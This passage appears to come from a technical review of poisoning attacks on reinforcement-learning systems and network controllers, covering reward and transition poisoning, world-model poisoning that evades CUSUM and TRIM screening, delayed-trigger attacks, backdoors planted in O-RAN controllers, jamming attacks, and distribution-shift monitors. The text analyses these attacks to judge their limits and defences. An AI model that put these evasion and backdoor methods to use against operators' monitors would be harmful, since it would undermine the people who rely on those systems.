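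The experiments covered eight tasks and six learning algorithms. Four tasks had a fixed list of actions, and four used simulated robots with continuous movements. The attacker could corrupt between 0.5% and 20% of the training steps. Xu and colleagues also capped the change per step and the total change per episode (one complete attempt at the task). They measured damage by the performance of the best policy the learner found at any point in training, averaged over ten runs.

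Random timing usually left this policy about as good as it was without an attack. The other two methods, action evasion and action inducing, usually made it much worse, but neither was consistently more effective. Action evasion did far more damage to one algorithm on a running task, while action inducing did more damage to another on a task of driving a car up a hill. Both failed in some cases, such as against one of the Q-learning algorithms in a lunar-landing game.

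These attacks corrupt few steps, but each change is large. Xu and colleagues set the per-step cap above the difference between the best and worst possible episode scores, divided by the maximum episode length, because they reasoned that smaller changes might not affect learning under any attack. When they varied the size of the changes, small ones had little effect. For the router, a 1,000-packet episode totals 20,000 ms on path A and 25,000 ms on path B, so the cap would have to exceed 5 ms per packet, which is more than five standard deviations of the noise. A three-standard-deviation test with a fixed reference would flag nearly every false report.

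They treated the limits as a stand-in for detection, assuming that an attack exceeding them would be easy to notice. No detector ran in the main experiments, so these results provide evidence about sparse poisoning but little about gradual poisoning.

These attacks could make a learner's policy worse, but the attacker could not choose what the policy would do instead. The attack in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Singh, 2023) led several current learners to a variety of target policies. It also changed only rewards, within a limited budget, and the attacker again knew neither the environment nor the algorithm.

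### Changing where an action seems to lead

An attacker can falsify the outcome of an action as well as its reward. Li, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments*, placed the attacker between the learner and its environment, where it could change both the reward and the next state. The attacker knew which outcomes were possible, but not their probabilities or the learning algorithm.

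After each action, the attack replaces the true next state with probability δ, drawing the false one at random from all the states that could have followed. If P is the true probability of a next state and N is the number of possible ones, the learner sees it with probability

(1 − δ)P + δ/N

Suppose that sending a packet over path A leaves a short queue 90% of the time and a long one 10% of the time. With δ = 0.2, the learner observes a long queue 18% of the time. Every false record describes something that could have happened, so a check for impossible transitions would accept all of them. But long queues now appear almost twice as often, and a monitor could detect the change by comparing their frequency with a clean reference.

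Li and colleagues set no fixed budget. Their algorithm, which they tested in a maze, minimises the squared changes to rewards plus a weighted penalty on δ², while making the target action look better than every alternative by a chosen margin. It estimates the unknown probabilities from the learner's own experience, so the attack improves as training continues. Their argument that the attack is stealthy assumes the learner doesn't know the true probabilities, an assumption that may not hold for an operator with months of old logs.

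### Poisoning a learned model of the environment

In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) made stealth a central aim of their attack, SWAAP, and tested it against several defences. The victim plans with a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen after each action. Before acting, it simulates 512 three-step action sequences with the model and carries out the first action of the best one. A network controller of this kind might predict how each routing choice would affect its queues.

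Developers often train such a model once on a large dataset and then fine-tune it periodically on newer, local data. In the main experiments, the victim trained on a million clean records and then fine-tuned on 5,000 new ones. The attacker could alter 500 (10%) of the new records. In each, it could replace the recorded next state but not the starting state, action or reward.

The attacker had full knowledge of the model's design, its weights before fine-tuning and the fine-tuning procedure, and also had a clean copy of the environment. Hu and colleagues describe this as a worst case. It is also realistic when a developer fine-tunes a model whose weights are public.

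The SWAAP attack first searches for a target model that leads the planner to poor decisions but still makes predictions close to what really happens. It then selects the 500 records that fit the target model worst and adjusts their outcomes until ordinary fine-tuning would push the victim's weights towards the target.

A penalty limits how visible the changes are. It is smallest when each false outcome is as far from the true one as the prediction of the victim's original model was. If that model missed the true outcome by 0.4 units, the penalty would favor moving the recorded outcome by about 0.4 units. A weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the penalty counts relative to steering the victim. Most of the main results used α = 0.9, and two tasks used 0.99.

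SWAAP lowered the average score on each of the twelve tasks by 4% to 25%. For five of them, the table also shows two measures of how visible the attack was. Batch deviation is the average gap between the fine-tuning records and the original model's predictions, as a fraction of the size of the predictions. Model error is a similar fraction for the victim's own predictions while it performs the task.

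| Task | Score, clean → poisoned | Batch deviation, clean → poisoned | Model error, clean → poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated dog, running | 637 → 478 | 0.051 → 0.052 | 0.052 → 0.064 |
| Simulated humanoid, walking | 868 → 775 | 0.090 → 0.090 | 0.092 → 0.110 |
| Simulated cheetah, running | 838 → 806 | 0.028 → 0.034 | 0.026 → 0.036 |
| Robot arm, soccer | 1,724 → 1,479 | 0.046 → 0.051 | 0.033 → 0.064 |
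| Robot arm, pushing | 1,784 → 1,641 | 0.080 → 0.081 | 0.080 → 0.171 |

The batch deviation hardly changed in most tasks, but it is an average over all 5,000 records, and only 500 of them were altered. In the cheetah task it rose by 0.006, so the deviation of the altered records must have risen by about 0.06 on average, which is twice the normal average deviation. Testing records individually might have found some of the altered ones.

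Hu and colleagues compared SWAAP, which searches for a harmful target, with a version that uses a randomly distorted target. SWAAP did more damage on ten of the twelve tasks, but the random version did more on the pushing task and slightly more on a block-stacking task. An attacker who could replace the victim's model outright would do much more harm, cutting the humanoid's walking score to 307 instead of 775.

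As a defence, Hu and colleagues screened the records with CUSUM before fine-tuning. The test accumulated the size of the gap between each record and the original model's prediction, and scored each trajectory (a sequence of consecutive records) by the highest total it reached. They set the alarm threshold on clean data, aiming for a 5% false-alarm rate.

On the pushing task with α = 0.1, where the attack was barely concealed, CUSUM flagged 40% of the poisoned trajectories and 6% of the clean ones. With α = 0.9, it flagged four of 50 poisoned trajectories and three of 50 clean ones, which is close to chance. On the walking task with α = 0.9, it flagged one of ten in each group. Those samples are too small to rule out a modest ability to detect the attack.

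CUSUM's reference was fixed here, as it was when the test caught the ramp on the two-path router, so a moving reference cannot explain the failure. More likely, the test failed because the monitor reduced each record to one number, the size of the prediction error, while the model represented each state with 512 numbers. The attack could change the direction of the errors, which determines how the model learns, without making them much larger. An attacker could not do this to the router's delay estimate, which is a single number. The monitor also scored each trajectory separately, so it could not combine weak evidence across trajectories.

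Hu and colleagues then tested TRIM, a defence used during fine-tuning that repeatedly discards the records that deviate most from the original model, and set it to discard 20%. On the walking task with α = 0.9, the average score was 866 without an attack, 521 with SWAAP, and 183 with both SWAAP and TRIM. They suspect that the altered records caused TRIM to discard clean ones. Scores varied widely between episodes, with standard deviations above 300 in both poisoned cases, so the size of the further drop with TRIM is uncertain.

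The walking score of 521 is much lower than the 775 in the table because the table's figure comes from the stricter setting, α = 0.99. On this task, CUSUM separated poisoned from clean trajectories equally poorly at both settings, so the large increase in damage did not make the attack easier for this monitor to detect.

A different check compares neighbouring records. In a stored sequence, the state that ends one record also begins the next, so changing only one copy leaves a mismatch. Hu and colleagues built a version of SWAAP that changes both copies. With 5% of the records poisoned, this version lowered the walking score to 784, but the batch deviation rose to 0.102.

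The last defence monitors the model's errors after deployment. This gave clearer signs of the attack in some tasks, and the error more than doubled on the pushing task. But by then the victim is already acting on the poisoned model. Hu and colleagues don't claim the attack is undetectable at this stage, and they acknowledge that stronger detectors might also catch it earlier.

In a preliminary test, the attacker knew less about the victim. It prepared the poison using a model trained only on the soccer task, while the victim was a different model trained on many tasks. The victim's soccer score fell from 1,380 to 1,115 and its pushing score from 1,290 to 1,064, though the scores again varied widely. The test used α = 0.1, the setting at which CUSUM had worked best on the pushing task. The results suggest that an attacker may not need the victim's exact weights, but they don't show that such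 an attack could stay hidden.

Like gradual poisoning, SWAAP makes many changes that are each small enough to resemble ordinary error, but its experiments made them all in a single round of fine-tuning rather than spreading them over time. Whether smaller changes over many rounds would add up, or later clean data would undo them, remains untested.

### Damage that waits for one update

In all these attacks, the learner's performance starts to fall once enough poison has taken effect, so an operator who monitors it may see a decline before the worst damage. In *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) designed an attack that avoids this early warning. They tested it on image classifiers, which are supervised learners, in simulations of online learning and of federated learning, where many devices train a shared model.

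The attacker can see the current model and adjust each batch of training data accordingly. During a long accumulative phase, the altered batches leave the classifier's accuracy almost unchanged but make the model more sensitive to one later batch, the trigger. A single update on the trigger batch then causes a large drop in accuracy.

This is possible because two models can make the same predictions and still react very differently to new data. Suppose a router predicts the delay on path A as the product of two weights, u and v, and corrects both after each report x:

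u ← u + β(x − uv)v

v ← v + β(x − uv)u

With u = 4 and v = 5, the prediction is 20 ms. If β is 0.001, one false report of 30 ms raises it to 20.4 ms. With u = 25 and v = 0.8, the prediction is also 20 ms, but the same report raises it to 26.3 ms, and the router switches to path B. The example shows only that the two pairs of weights differ in how sensitive they are to a false report. Ordinary false reports on one path could not move the weights from the first pair to the second, but a large neural network has far more weights for an attacker to exploit.

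A steady drift leaves more evidence than an accumulative phase does. When the ramp on the two-path router is halfway to the switch, the router still chooses A and its packets still take 20 ms, so a monitor of actual delay would detect no problem. But the router's estimate has risen to 22.5 ms, and comparing it with independent measurements would expose the error. After an accumulative phase, the model's predictions are still accurate, so a test of accuracy would find nothing until the trigger arrives. Undoing the final update would then restore the accuracy but leave the model sensitive, so the next trigger could do the same damage.

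The attack still has to alter data throughout the accumulative phase, so a monitor that checks the incoming data has a long time to find it. Accumulative poisoning also differs from backdoor attacks, which researchers have tested in radio networks, because its trigger does damage by updating the model rather than by activating a response the model has already learned.

Yu and colleagues describe a similar delay in reinforcement learning, where poison stays hidden while a policy trains offline on stored data and does harm once the policy is fine-tuned online. If a controller learns first from old logs and then from live traffic, a test between the two stages could miss this poison. *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found little earlier work on poisoning offline learners, and less than on poisoning online ones.

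### What games and simulated robots leave out

A learner in a game receives one stream of data, and most of these attackers can alter any sample in it. A network controller may receive reports from thousands of clients, of which the attacker controls only some. Hu and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of the remaining honest reports when they kept the number of poisoned records at 500 and added clean ones. As the poisoned share fell from 10% to 2%, the walking score rose from 521 to 679, compared with 866 on clean data. The fivefold increase in data therefore removed less than half of the damage.

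That attacker could still choose the 500 most useful records, whereas a compromised host is limited to its own reports. When Hu and colleagues selected the poisoned records at random at the stricter setting, the walking score fell by 46 points instead of 93. Random selection only roughly approximates a host's limited access, but the result suggests that a good part of the attack's strength comes from choosing which records to poison.

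**Shared telemetry.** In these simulations, a single learner receives the only record of each outcome, so it has no second source to check that record against. In a network, several controllers may use the same measurement of a link's delay, so one false value could mislead all of them. Sharing can also help a defender who compares several devices' measurements of the same link.

The physics of a simulated robot doesn't change with the time of day, so a clean reference is easy to collect. Xu and colleagues also assume a fixed environment to predict how the learner will respond to false rewards. Network traffic varies, so a controller's prediction errors may be larger in the evening than at night even without an attack. An attack like SWAAP, which matches its changes to the usual prediction error, could then make larger changes in the evening. Changing traffic could also hinder the attacker,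 since poison designed for one traffic pattern may have little effect under another.

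## Experiments on learned network controllers

Research on network controllers shows what attackers can do when they have access to only some of the clients and links that supply the data. However, several of the systems studied follow fixed rules instead of learning, and some of the attacks have been argued for but not tested.

### False reports to a controller that serves a group

One of three case studies by Meier and colleagues examines Pytheas, a system that tries to improve the quality of services such as streaming video. It groups clients with similar connections, such as those that share an internet provider or location. Clients report the quality they receive, and Pytheas uses these reports to choose an option for the whole group, usually the best so far but sometimes another. This works like a multi-armed bandit that never stops learning, which makes Pytheas the closest of the three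 case studies to an online-learning controller.

The attacker runs a botnet, a collection of hijacked machines, which falsely report low throughput and poor quality. Pytheas responds by lowering the video quality for everyone in their group. An attacker on the network path can get the same result by dropping some group members' packets, so that their truthful reports show poor performance. Outsiders can often work out who belongs to a group because membership typically depends on features such as network address and location.

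Suppose Pytheas chose between two servers by average reported throughput, and clients actually received 5 Mbps from server A and 4.5 Mbps from server B. If 20% of the clients falsely reported 2 Mbps from A, the average for A would drop to 4.4 Mbps and the whole group would move to B. As with the two-path router, the attack works when the attacker's share of the reports times the size of the lie exceeds the gap between the options.

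A variant of the attack upsets load balancing. An attacker on the path, or an insider, slows traffic to one site of a content delivery network (a set of servers that hold copies of the same content) and favours traffic to the others. Entire groups of users then switch to another site and may overload it. Meier and colleagues add that users may stay away after the attack ends. Google found that people who got slower search results made fewer searches, and still searched less after the speed returned to normal.

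Meier and colleagues argued from the design of Pytheas that these attacks are possible, but did not measure them. Their work therefore does not show how many false clients an attacker would need in practice, or whether introducing the false reports slowly would help.

As a safeguard, they suggest that Pytheas check how throughput varies within each group. If a few clients report low throughput while the rest report high throughput, either the group is badly formed or some reports are false, and Pytheas can handle the slow clients separately. In the example, this would isolate the clients that report 2 Mbps. Having 40% of the clients report 3.7 Mbps also pulls the average below 4.5 Mbps, and the check would have more trouble with this if honest clients often differ by that much. Because the check compares clients with each other at the same moment, earlier reports don't shift its baseline,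 and an attacker would gain little by lowering the false figures slowly.

### Fixed rules with a memory

Blink, the second case, reroutes traffic around failed links. When a path fails, senders receive no acknowledgements and retransmit their packets, so a burst of retransmissions suggests a failure. For each block of destination addresses, Blink monitors a small sample of flows, typically 64, where a flow is the sequence of packets in one connection. If half of them retransmit, Blink reroutes traffic for that block. An attacker can change which flows are in the sample, although the rule itself is fixed.

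A flow leaves Blink's sample when it ends or sends no packets for two seconds, and another flow takes its place. The attacker creates flows that never pause, so they stay in the sample while legitimate flows leave. The malicious share grows until Blink replaces the whole sample, which it does every 8.5 minutes. Once malicious flows fill half the sample, retransmissions on them make Blink report a failure that never happened and reroute the traffic, possibly onto a path that the attacker controls.

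Meier and colleagues modelled how fast the sample fills. If a fraction q of the flows is malicious and an honest flow stays in the sample for an average time T, the probability that the attacker holds a given place after time t is

p = 1 − (1 − q)^(t/T)

For one destination in a recorded traffic trace, T was 8.37 seconds. Meier and colleagues calculated that, with 5.25% malicious traffic, the attacker would hold 32 of the 64 places after 172 seconds on average. The printed formula gives about 108 seconds for these values, so they must have calculated the 172 seconds differently. In a simulated network with 2,000 honest and 105 malicious flows, the attacker took about 200 seconds to reach 32 places. All three times are well under 8.5 minutes. Meier and colleagues consider 5% of a popular destination's traffic substantial, but within reach of a small botnet.

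Of the three, Blink comes closest to showing gradual corruption in an experiment. While the sample fills, testing flows individually would not catch the malicious ones, and only their growing share reveals the attack. However, the damage can build only until the next reset, which discards everything the attacker has accumulated. By the printed formula, a reset every minute would leave the attacker with about 21 places on average, well short of 32.

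Meier and colleagues propose a safeguard for Blink based on the timing of retransmissions. After a real failure, how long each sender waits before retransmitting depends on its own round-trip delay. Blink could measure round-trip delays over many flows, predict how the retransmissions should spread out over time, and ignore bursts that do not fit. To imitate a real failure, the attacker would have to know the delays of the honest flows, which are hard to obtain from a compromised host or a single link.

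PCC, the third case, decides how fast a computer should send data. It tries a slightly higher and a slightly lower rate, scores each by throughput and loss, and moves towards the better one. An attacker on the path who knows the scoring formula can drop just enough packets to make both rates score the same. PCC then repeats the test with larger steps, up to 5% either way, and never settles on a rate. A flow that should run at 100 Mbps would keep moving between 95 and 105 Mbps.

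Meier and colleagues argue that an attacker who did this to many flows with the same destination could cause large swings in traffic there, but they did not test the attack. The size of the swings depends on timing. If 1,000 flows of 10 Mbps moved up and down together, the total would swing by 500 Mbps in each direction, but if each moved independently, the typical swing would be only about 16 Mbps. As safeguards, they propose watching for losses that always fall in the faster or the slower trials, and reducing the largest step. PCC experiments continually, but its rule for interpreting the results is fixed, so the attack leaves the rule unchanged after it ends.

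For data-driven systems in general, Meier and colleagues recommend using an external supervisor, with its own model of plausible network behavior, to limit what the controller may do. They concede that consulting the supervisor takes time, and these systems are meant to react quickly.

### Routing by measured delay

Meier and colleagues also list routing systems that choose paths by measured performance. RON, a network built on top of the ordinary internet, sends test packets between its nodes and reroutes traffic when performance drops. An attacker on the path could drop or delay the test packets to push traffic elsewhere. Google's Espresso and a similar system at Facebook measure the traffic itself, so the attacker would have to slow that traffic. These attacks, too, are argued for without experiments, and none involves an attacker changing a learner's rule.

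Q-routing, Boyan and Littman's early learning router, has a more direct weakness, because a router never checks its neighbours' estimates against the actual arrival time. Suppose the true time is 20 ms through neighbour Y, which an attacker controls, and 18 ms through neighbour Z. If Y lowers its stated estimate by a further 0.1 ms at every update, and the learning rate is 0.5, the router switches to Y after about 21 updates. This is a calculation, not an experimental result, and it assumes that the router keeps sending some packets through Y while Z still looks better. The router gets estimates for the path through Y only from Y, so it has no other report to compare them with. Confirmation of arrival from the destination would provide this check.

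### Jamming a base station that learns

Radio networks provide the closest measured case of poisoning a reinforcement learner in operation. Operators can divide a base station's capacity into slices, each reserved for one kind of service, and several research systems learn how to allocate that capacity. *How to Attack and Defend NextG Radio Access Network Slicing* (Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2021) simulates a base station that uses Q-learning to assign 11 resource blocks, its units of capacity. The base station earns a reward between 1 and 5 for each request it serves successfully, depending on the request's priority. It updates its Q table throughout, with a learning rate of 0.1.

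The attacker has no access to the base station's software or records. It transmits noise on some blocks, so the requests on them fail and earn no reward. The base station then learns to assign low value to good allocations. The attacker uses its own Q-learner to choose which blocks to jam. It senses which blocks are free, jams some of them, and listens for the short messages that phones send after a failed transmission, which it can detect without decoding. The failures are real, so a telemetry integrity check would not help.

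Without jamming, the average reward was 3.03. After 10,000 time slots with up to five jammed blocks, it had fallen by 2.71, or about 90%. Jamming a single block cut it by nearly half. These losses came from both failed transmissions and bad learning. But a simpler attacker, which always jammed the blocks where it expected to do the most immediate damage, was so predictable that the base station learned to work around it, and the reward kept rising during the attack.

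Shi and colleagues stress that the harm continues after the jamming stops. They report recovery times of up to 2,086 slots, or about half a second at 0.23 ms per slot, after a 2.3-second attack. But they judged recovery by the average reward over the previous 1,000 slots, almost all of which were jammed just after an attack. Even if the base station returned to normal immediately, the average would still include jammed slots for about 1,000 more slots.

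The reported figures suggest that most of the apparent aftermath comes from the averaging. If the base station had recovered immediately, the gap in the average would have shrunk steadily to zero over 1,000 slots, for a total of half the largest gap times 1,000. For the attack on five blocks, that total would be 2.714 × 500 = 1,357, compared with the reported 1,410. The difference of 53 is about what the base station normally earns in 17 slots. By this estimate, the corrupted Q table did little damage once accurate rewards returned, as expected from a learner that corrects a tenth of each error.

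One defence that Shi and colleagues tried stops all updates to the Q table when the running average of the reward drops by 10%. Every attack they ran against the 11-block station cut the average by at least a third. They did not test an attack that kept the loss below 10%, which would not trigger the rule.

*Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing* (Tashman and Cherkaoui, 2026) simulates a similar attack on a base station that uses a neural network instead of a Q table. The base station serves three slices: fast mobile data, which needs five resource blocks; highly reliable low-delay traffic, which needs three; and simple connected devices, which need one. The attacker can jam five blocks at a time. It learned to jam the second and third slices together, which takes four blocks, rather than use all five on the data slice. Those two slices persistently missed their guaranteed service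 levels, while the data slice was hardly affected.

After the jamming ended, the reward returned to the level of a base station that had never been attacked, and Tashman and Cherkaoui conclude that the policy suffered no permanent damage. They did not run a frozen policy under the same jamming, which would have shown how much of the lost reward came from learning and how much from the noise itself.

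Both attacks ran at their full permitted strength from the start. The jammer of Shi and colleagues became more effective over time because it was still learning where to aim, but it did not reduce its strength to avoid notice. Any operator who watched performance would easily notice the reward falling by a third or more.

*Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026) describes a subtler way to corrupt the reward in cognitive radio, where devices share frequencies with licensed users. The attacker knows the environment and the learning algorithm. During training, it reverses the sign of the reward or shrinks it, but only when the learner's recent rewards exceed a threshold. If the threshold is 5, for example, a reward of 8 might become −8 or 4. An operator may see a learner that never gets very good instead of one that suddenly gets worse. This is not gradual poisoning either, because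 the changes are large and start as soon as the learner passes the threshold.

Tashman and Cherkaoui describe earlier work on Rogue Cell, an attack in which a malicious cell in a network shared by several operators reports false performance figures. The software that steers traffic between cells relies on these figures and gives the malicious cell more than its fair share of capacity.

### Backdoors planted before deployment

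An attacker with access to the training data may not need to interact with the live network until the attack. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular input, the trigger, sets off a response that the attacker trained into it. Lacava, Maxenti and colleagues (2025), in *How to Poison an xApp*, built a test system called MalO-RAN to plant backdoors in reinforcement-learning controllers for O-RAN. An xApp is an application that runs on O-RAN's controller and adjusts the network in a second or less.

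The tested controller divided 50 units of radio capacity among three slices. It learned from 73 hours of measurements that earlier researchers recorded on Colosseum, a large radio-network emulator. The attacker wanted the controller to cut the mobile-data slice to three units whenever the trigger appeared. During training, the attacker inserted the trigger into some records and changed the rewards so that this cut looked good.

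Lacava and colleagues compared two published methods, TrojDRL and SleeperNets. TrojDRL changes each reward by a fixed amount, while SleeperNets adjusts its changes based on the outcome of a whole training episode. The success rate is the share of triggered inputs to which the controller responded as the attacker wanted.

| Share of training records poisoned | TrojDRL success rate | SleeperNets success rate |
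|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | about 0.006 | 0.03 |
| 1% | about 0.004 | about 0.91 |
| 10% | about 0.004 | about 0.91 |
| 25% | about 0.003 | about 0.01 |

SleeperNets therefore worked only in a middle range of poisoning rates. Lacava and colleagues suggest that it may have failed at 25% because the controller learned to disregard measurements that no longer matched the rewards, or because the heavy poisoning made it always choose the three-unit allocation, even without the trigger. In the second case, the damage would have been so visible that no operator would deploy the controller.

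A poisoned controller then ran on a live network in the emulator, with one user downloading data. About 21 seconds into the test, the attacker sent the trigger. The data slice dropped from around 30 units of capacity to three, and the user's throughput fell by 87% on average. This 87% figure is the "average network performance degradation" in the paper's summary, but it describes one user in one test.

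Lacava and colleagues chose the values in one of the two triggers to look ordinary: 19 connected users and a reading of 15 for the phone's spare transmission power. Both are within the normal range, but neither occurs in the recorded data, where the power reading is always 0 or 31. A monitor that compared each record with previously seen values could have flagged this trigger immediately. The other trigger used impossible negative values and worked equally well, so the controller did not usefully check its inputs.

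MalO-RAN corrupts the controller before deployment. The policy does not drift in service, and the damage begins abruptly when the trigger arrives, so a monitor that looks for slow change in the live network would be poorly suited to detecting this attack. Lacava and colleagues concentrated on an attacker who controls the training, such as a dishonest supplier in a marketplace for xApps. According to them, O-RAN's specifications require offline training before deployment and leave online training for fine-tuning. This is one reason they thought an attacker who could only tamper with measurements was less likely, and they left that case for later work.

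### Agents that defend a network

In a software-defined network, a central program configures all the switches, so a learner connected to that program can rearrange the whole network. In *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking* (2018), Han, Rubinstein and colleagues trained such learners to contain an intruder. Their emulated network had 32 machines and 48 links. The intruder started with control of three machines and tried to reach a critical server. At each step, the learner saw which machines were compromised and which links were on. It could isolate a machine, reconnect one, move the server or do nothing.

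Without poisoning, the two defenders, which used different learning algorithms, kept 21 and 20 machines safe and connected to the server. Han and colleagues then poisoned the training in two ways. The first reversed the sign of the reward in 5% of the learner's experiences, chosen to increase its error as much as possible. This slowed learning, sometimes a great deal, but the defender still found the best actions. The reason may be that 5% is too few reversals to change how the actions rank. If the reversals were random, for example, an action worth 10 would appear to be worth 9, and one worth 5 would appear to be worth 4.5.

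The second attack falsified the defender's observations. In each one, the attacker could report one healthy machine as compromised and one compromised machine as healthy, changing two of the 80 values. The average number of machines saved fell from 21 to 3.3 for one defender and from 20 to 4.9 for the other.

This attacker could pick any two machines each time, which in practice would require controlling reports from much of the network. Han and colleagues therefore limited the choice to two machines for each kind of false report. This weakened the attack, but the defenders still saved fewer than half as many machines as they did with no attack. An attacker who lacked access to the defender's model and trained a substitute did almost as much damage. The attack also worked when it falsified only the first three steps of each training episode. As a countermeasure, Han and colleagues raised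 positive rewards by 5% for actions the defender had chosen deliberately, and early tests suggested this made the training much less vulnerable.

The researchers describe the defender as an online system that keeps training on new data, but their experiments poisoned a series of training episodes that all began from the same situation. Each false observation was small and plausible, as in gradual poisoning, but the attack did not grow over time, though one of the researchers, Rubinstein, had earlier helped develop the Boiling Frog attack on traffic detectors.

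Borchjes, Nyirenda and Leenen (2023), in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Security in Software Defined Networks*, adapted the second attack to a game in which both the intruder and the defender learn as they play. They tested two algorithms, DDQN and NEC2DQN, in each role, in sets of ten games with limits of 5,000, 50,000 and 500,000 turns. As a defender, DDQN, which Han and colleagues also used, won three of ten games at the 50,000-turn limit without poisoning and one with it. At the 500,000-turn limit, its wins fell from five to one. Poisoning did not change the number of games NEC2DQN won as a defender, which was six at the 50,000-turn limit and three at the 500,000-turn limit.

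Ten games per set are too few to be conclusive. If poisoning had no effect, a difference of at least five wins to one would still occur about 14% of the time. The short-game results are also doubtful because the lengths of the ten games with poisoning are identical in both tables, even though the algorithms had swapped roles. This suggests a copying error. Borchjes and colleagues conclude that DDQN is the more vulnerable algorithm, which the longer games suggest but do not prove.

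### False reports to traffic signals

Researchers have also attacked road traffic controllers, which similarly allocate limited capacity according to reports from users that may be false. In *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles* (2021), a small group of vehicles sends false information to signals that have already completed their training, so the attack is evasion rather than poisoning. The vehicles do not know the signals' policy and learn by trial and error which false reports shorten their own journeys.

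*A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (2026) criticises earlier work for assuming unrealistically strong attackers. Its own attacker is a single person at the roadside who can observe one lane, has no access to the model, and sends reports of nonexistent vehicles to change which direction gets a green light. The attack targets the controller's traffic observations rather than its learning. If such a controller kept learning in service, however, it might learn that giving the fake vehicles' lane a green light clears queues that never existed.

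### Online learning and gradual attacks together

The table sorts these attacks by whether the controller was learning while the attack ran and whether the attacker built it up slowly.

| Study and target | Did the controller learn during the attack? | Was the attack gradual? |
|---|---|---|
| Meier and colleagues: Pytheas (argued only) | Yes, online | No gradual version proposed |
| Meier and colleagues: Blink | No, fixed rule | Partly: the sample fills over minutes, then the false signal comes at once |
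| Meier and colleagues: PCC (argued only) | No, fixed rule | No |
| Shi and colleagues: radio slicing | Yes, online | No, sustained jamming |
| Tashman and Cherkaoui: radio slicing | Yes, online | No, sustained jamming |
| *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS*: cognitive radio | Yes, in a training phase | No, large changes whenever rewards are high |
| Lacava and colleagues: O-RAN slicing | No, poisoned before deployment | No, sudden trigger |
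| Han and colleagues: network defence | Yes, in training episodes | No, same strength throughout |
| Borchjes and colleagues: network defence | Yes, during play | No |
| *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles* | No, already trained | No, false inputs |
| *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* | Not the target of the attack | No, false inputs |

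None of these studies tested a gradual attack on a controller that was learning in service. The simulation by Shi and colleagues would need little change to test one. It already covers one to five jammed blocks, so the attacker could begin by occasionally jamming a single block and add more over a run much longer than 2.3 seconds.

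## Experiments on monitors of distribution shift in network control

A gradual attack on a controller that learns in service would also have to evade any monitor the operator runs. Researchers have built several monitors for natural distribution shift, such as new traffic patterns or faulty sensors. These monitors compare a reinforcement learner's current conditions with those it trained in. None of the experiments below includes an attacker, and most use a frozen policy. The experiments still show what evidence each monitor uses and what reference it compares that evidence with, which largely determines how it would respond to gradual poisoning.

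A monitor can measure the controller's inputs, rewards, choice of actions or uncertainty, or how the environment responds to its actions. The experiments in this section cover video streaming, road traffic, simulated robots and radio slicing. None involves packet routing or load balancing between servers, so applying the results to those tasks needs further justification.

### Three signals in video streaming

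A video player downloads a film in short chunks and chooses a picture quality for each one. If the quality is too high for the connection, playback stops. Pensieve, a reinforcement learner, trains offline on recorded connection speeds and then chooses the quality with a frozen policy. Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that Pensieve outperformed a simple rule called Buffer-Based when the training and test data came from the same source. On data from other sources, Pensieve usually did worse than the rule, and sometimes worse than random choices. Rotman et al. therefore added a monitor that switches the player to Buffer-Based when it detects unfamiliar conditions, and compared three signals for triggering the switch.

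The input monitor calculates the mean and standard deviation of the last ten connection speeds. It passes the latest five of these pairs (30 for artificial data) to a one-class support vector machine, which has learned a boundary around most of the training samples. If three samples in a row fall outside the boundary, the player switches to Buffer-Based.

The action monitor uses five versions of Pensieve that differ only in their random starting weights. At each decision, it discards the two whose outputs are furthest from the average, then measures disagreement as the sum of the Kullback-Leibler divergences of the other three from their average. Strong disagreement suggests that the training data did not determine the right choice. The value monitor does the same with five networks that estimate future reward, but uses plain differences instead of divergences. Both monitors switch to Buffer-Based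 if the variance of the disagreement over the last five decisions exceeds a threshold several times in a row.

Rotman and colleagues set the thresholds so that all three monitors performed equally well on familiar data. On that data, Pensieve with a monitor did better than Buffer-Based but worse than Pensieve alone, because the monitor sometimes switched to Buffer-Based unnecessarily. They then tested 30 combinations in which the training and test data came from different sources, using recordings from mobile networks in Norway and Belgium and four artificial datasets. On a scale where random choices score 0 and Buffer-Based scores 1, every monitor improved Pensieve's minimum, average and median scores.

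The input monitor had the best minimum and average, and the value monitor had the highest single score. The action monitor's average was still below 0. Rotman and colleagues suspect that the five versions had learned different but equally good policies. Such versions would disagree even on familiar data, which would require a higher threshold.

All three monitors use the training data as a fixed reference, so a slow fall in connection speed would eventually cross the input monitor's boundary. The other two would probably be worse at detecting gradual change, because their alarm rule uses the variance of the disagreement instead of its level. If the disagreement suddenly rises by 1, its variance over five decisions reaches 0.24, compared with 0.0002 if the same rise is spread over 100 decisions. This is an inference from the rule, since the experiments did not include slow changes.

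Each check took between 0.5 and 4 milliseconds, which is negligible for a player that makes a decision every few seconds. A 10-gigabit-per-second link can send a full-size packet every 1.2 microseconds. A router on such a link therefore could not run these checks on every packet and would have to test samples or summaries.

### How much shift a traffic signal can tolerate

Unfamiliar inputs do not always harm a controller, so an operator has to know how large a shift must be to cause harm. Two studies of road traffic signals measured this.

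Tonguz and Taschin (2025), in *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning*, trained a reinforcement learner at a simulated intersection in Utah on one hour of traffic recorded from 7 to 8 a.m. They described traffic by the share of vehicles making each of eight movements, such as a left turn from one direction. They measured shift as the largest difference in any one movement's share between the training and test traffic. They called this the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, although that distance normally compares cumulative shares.

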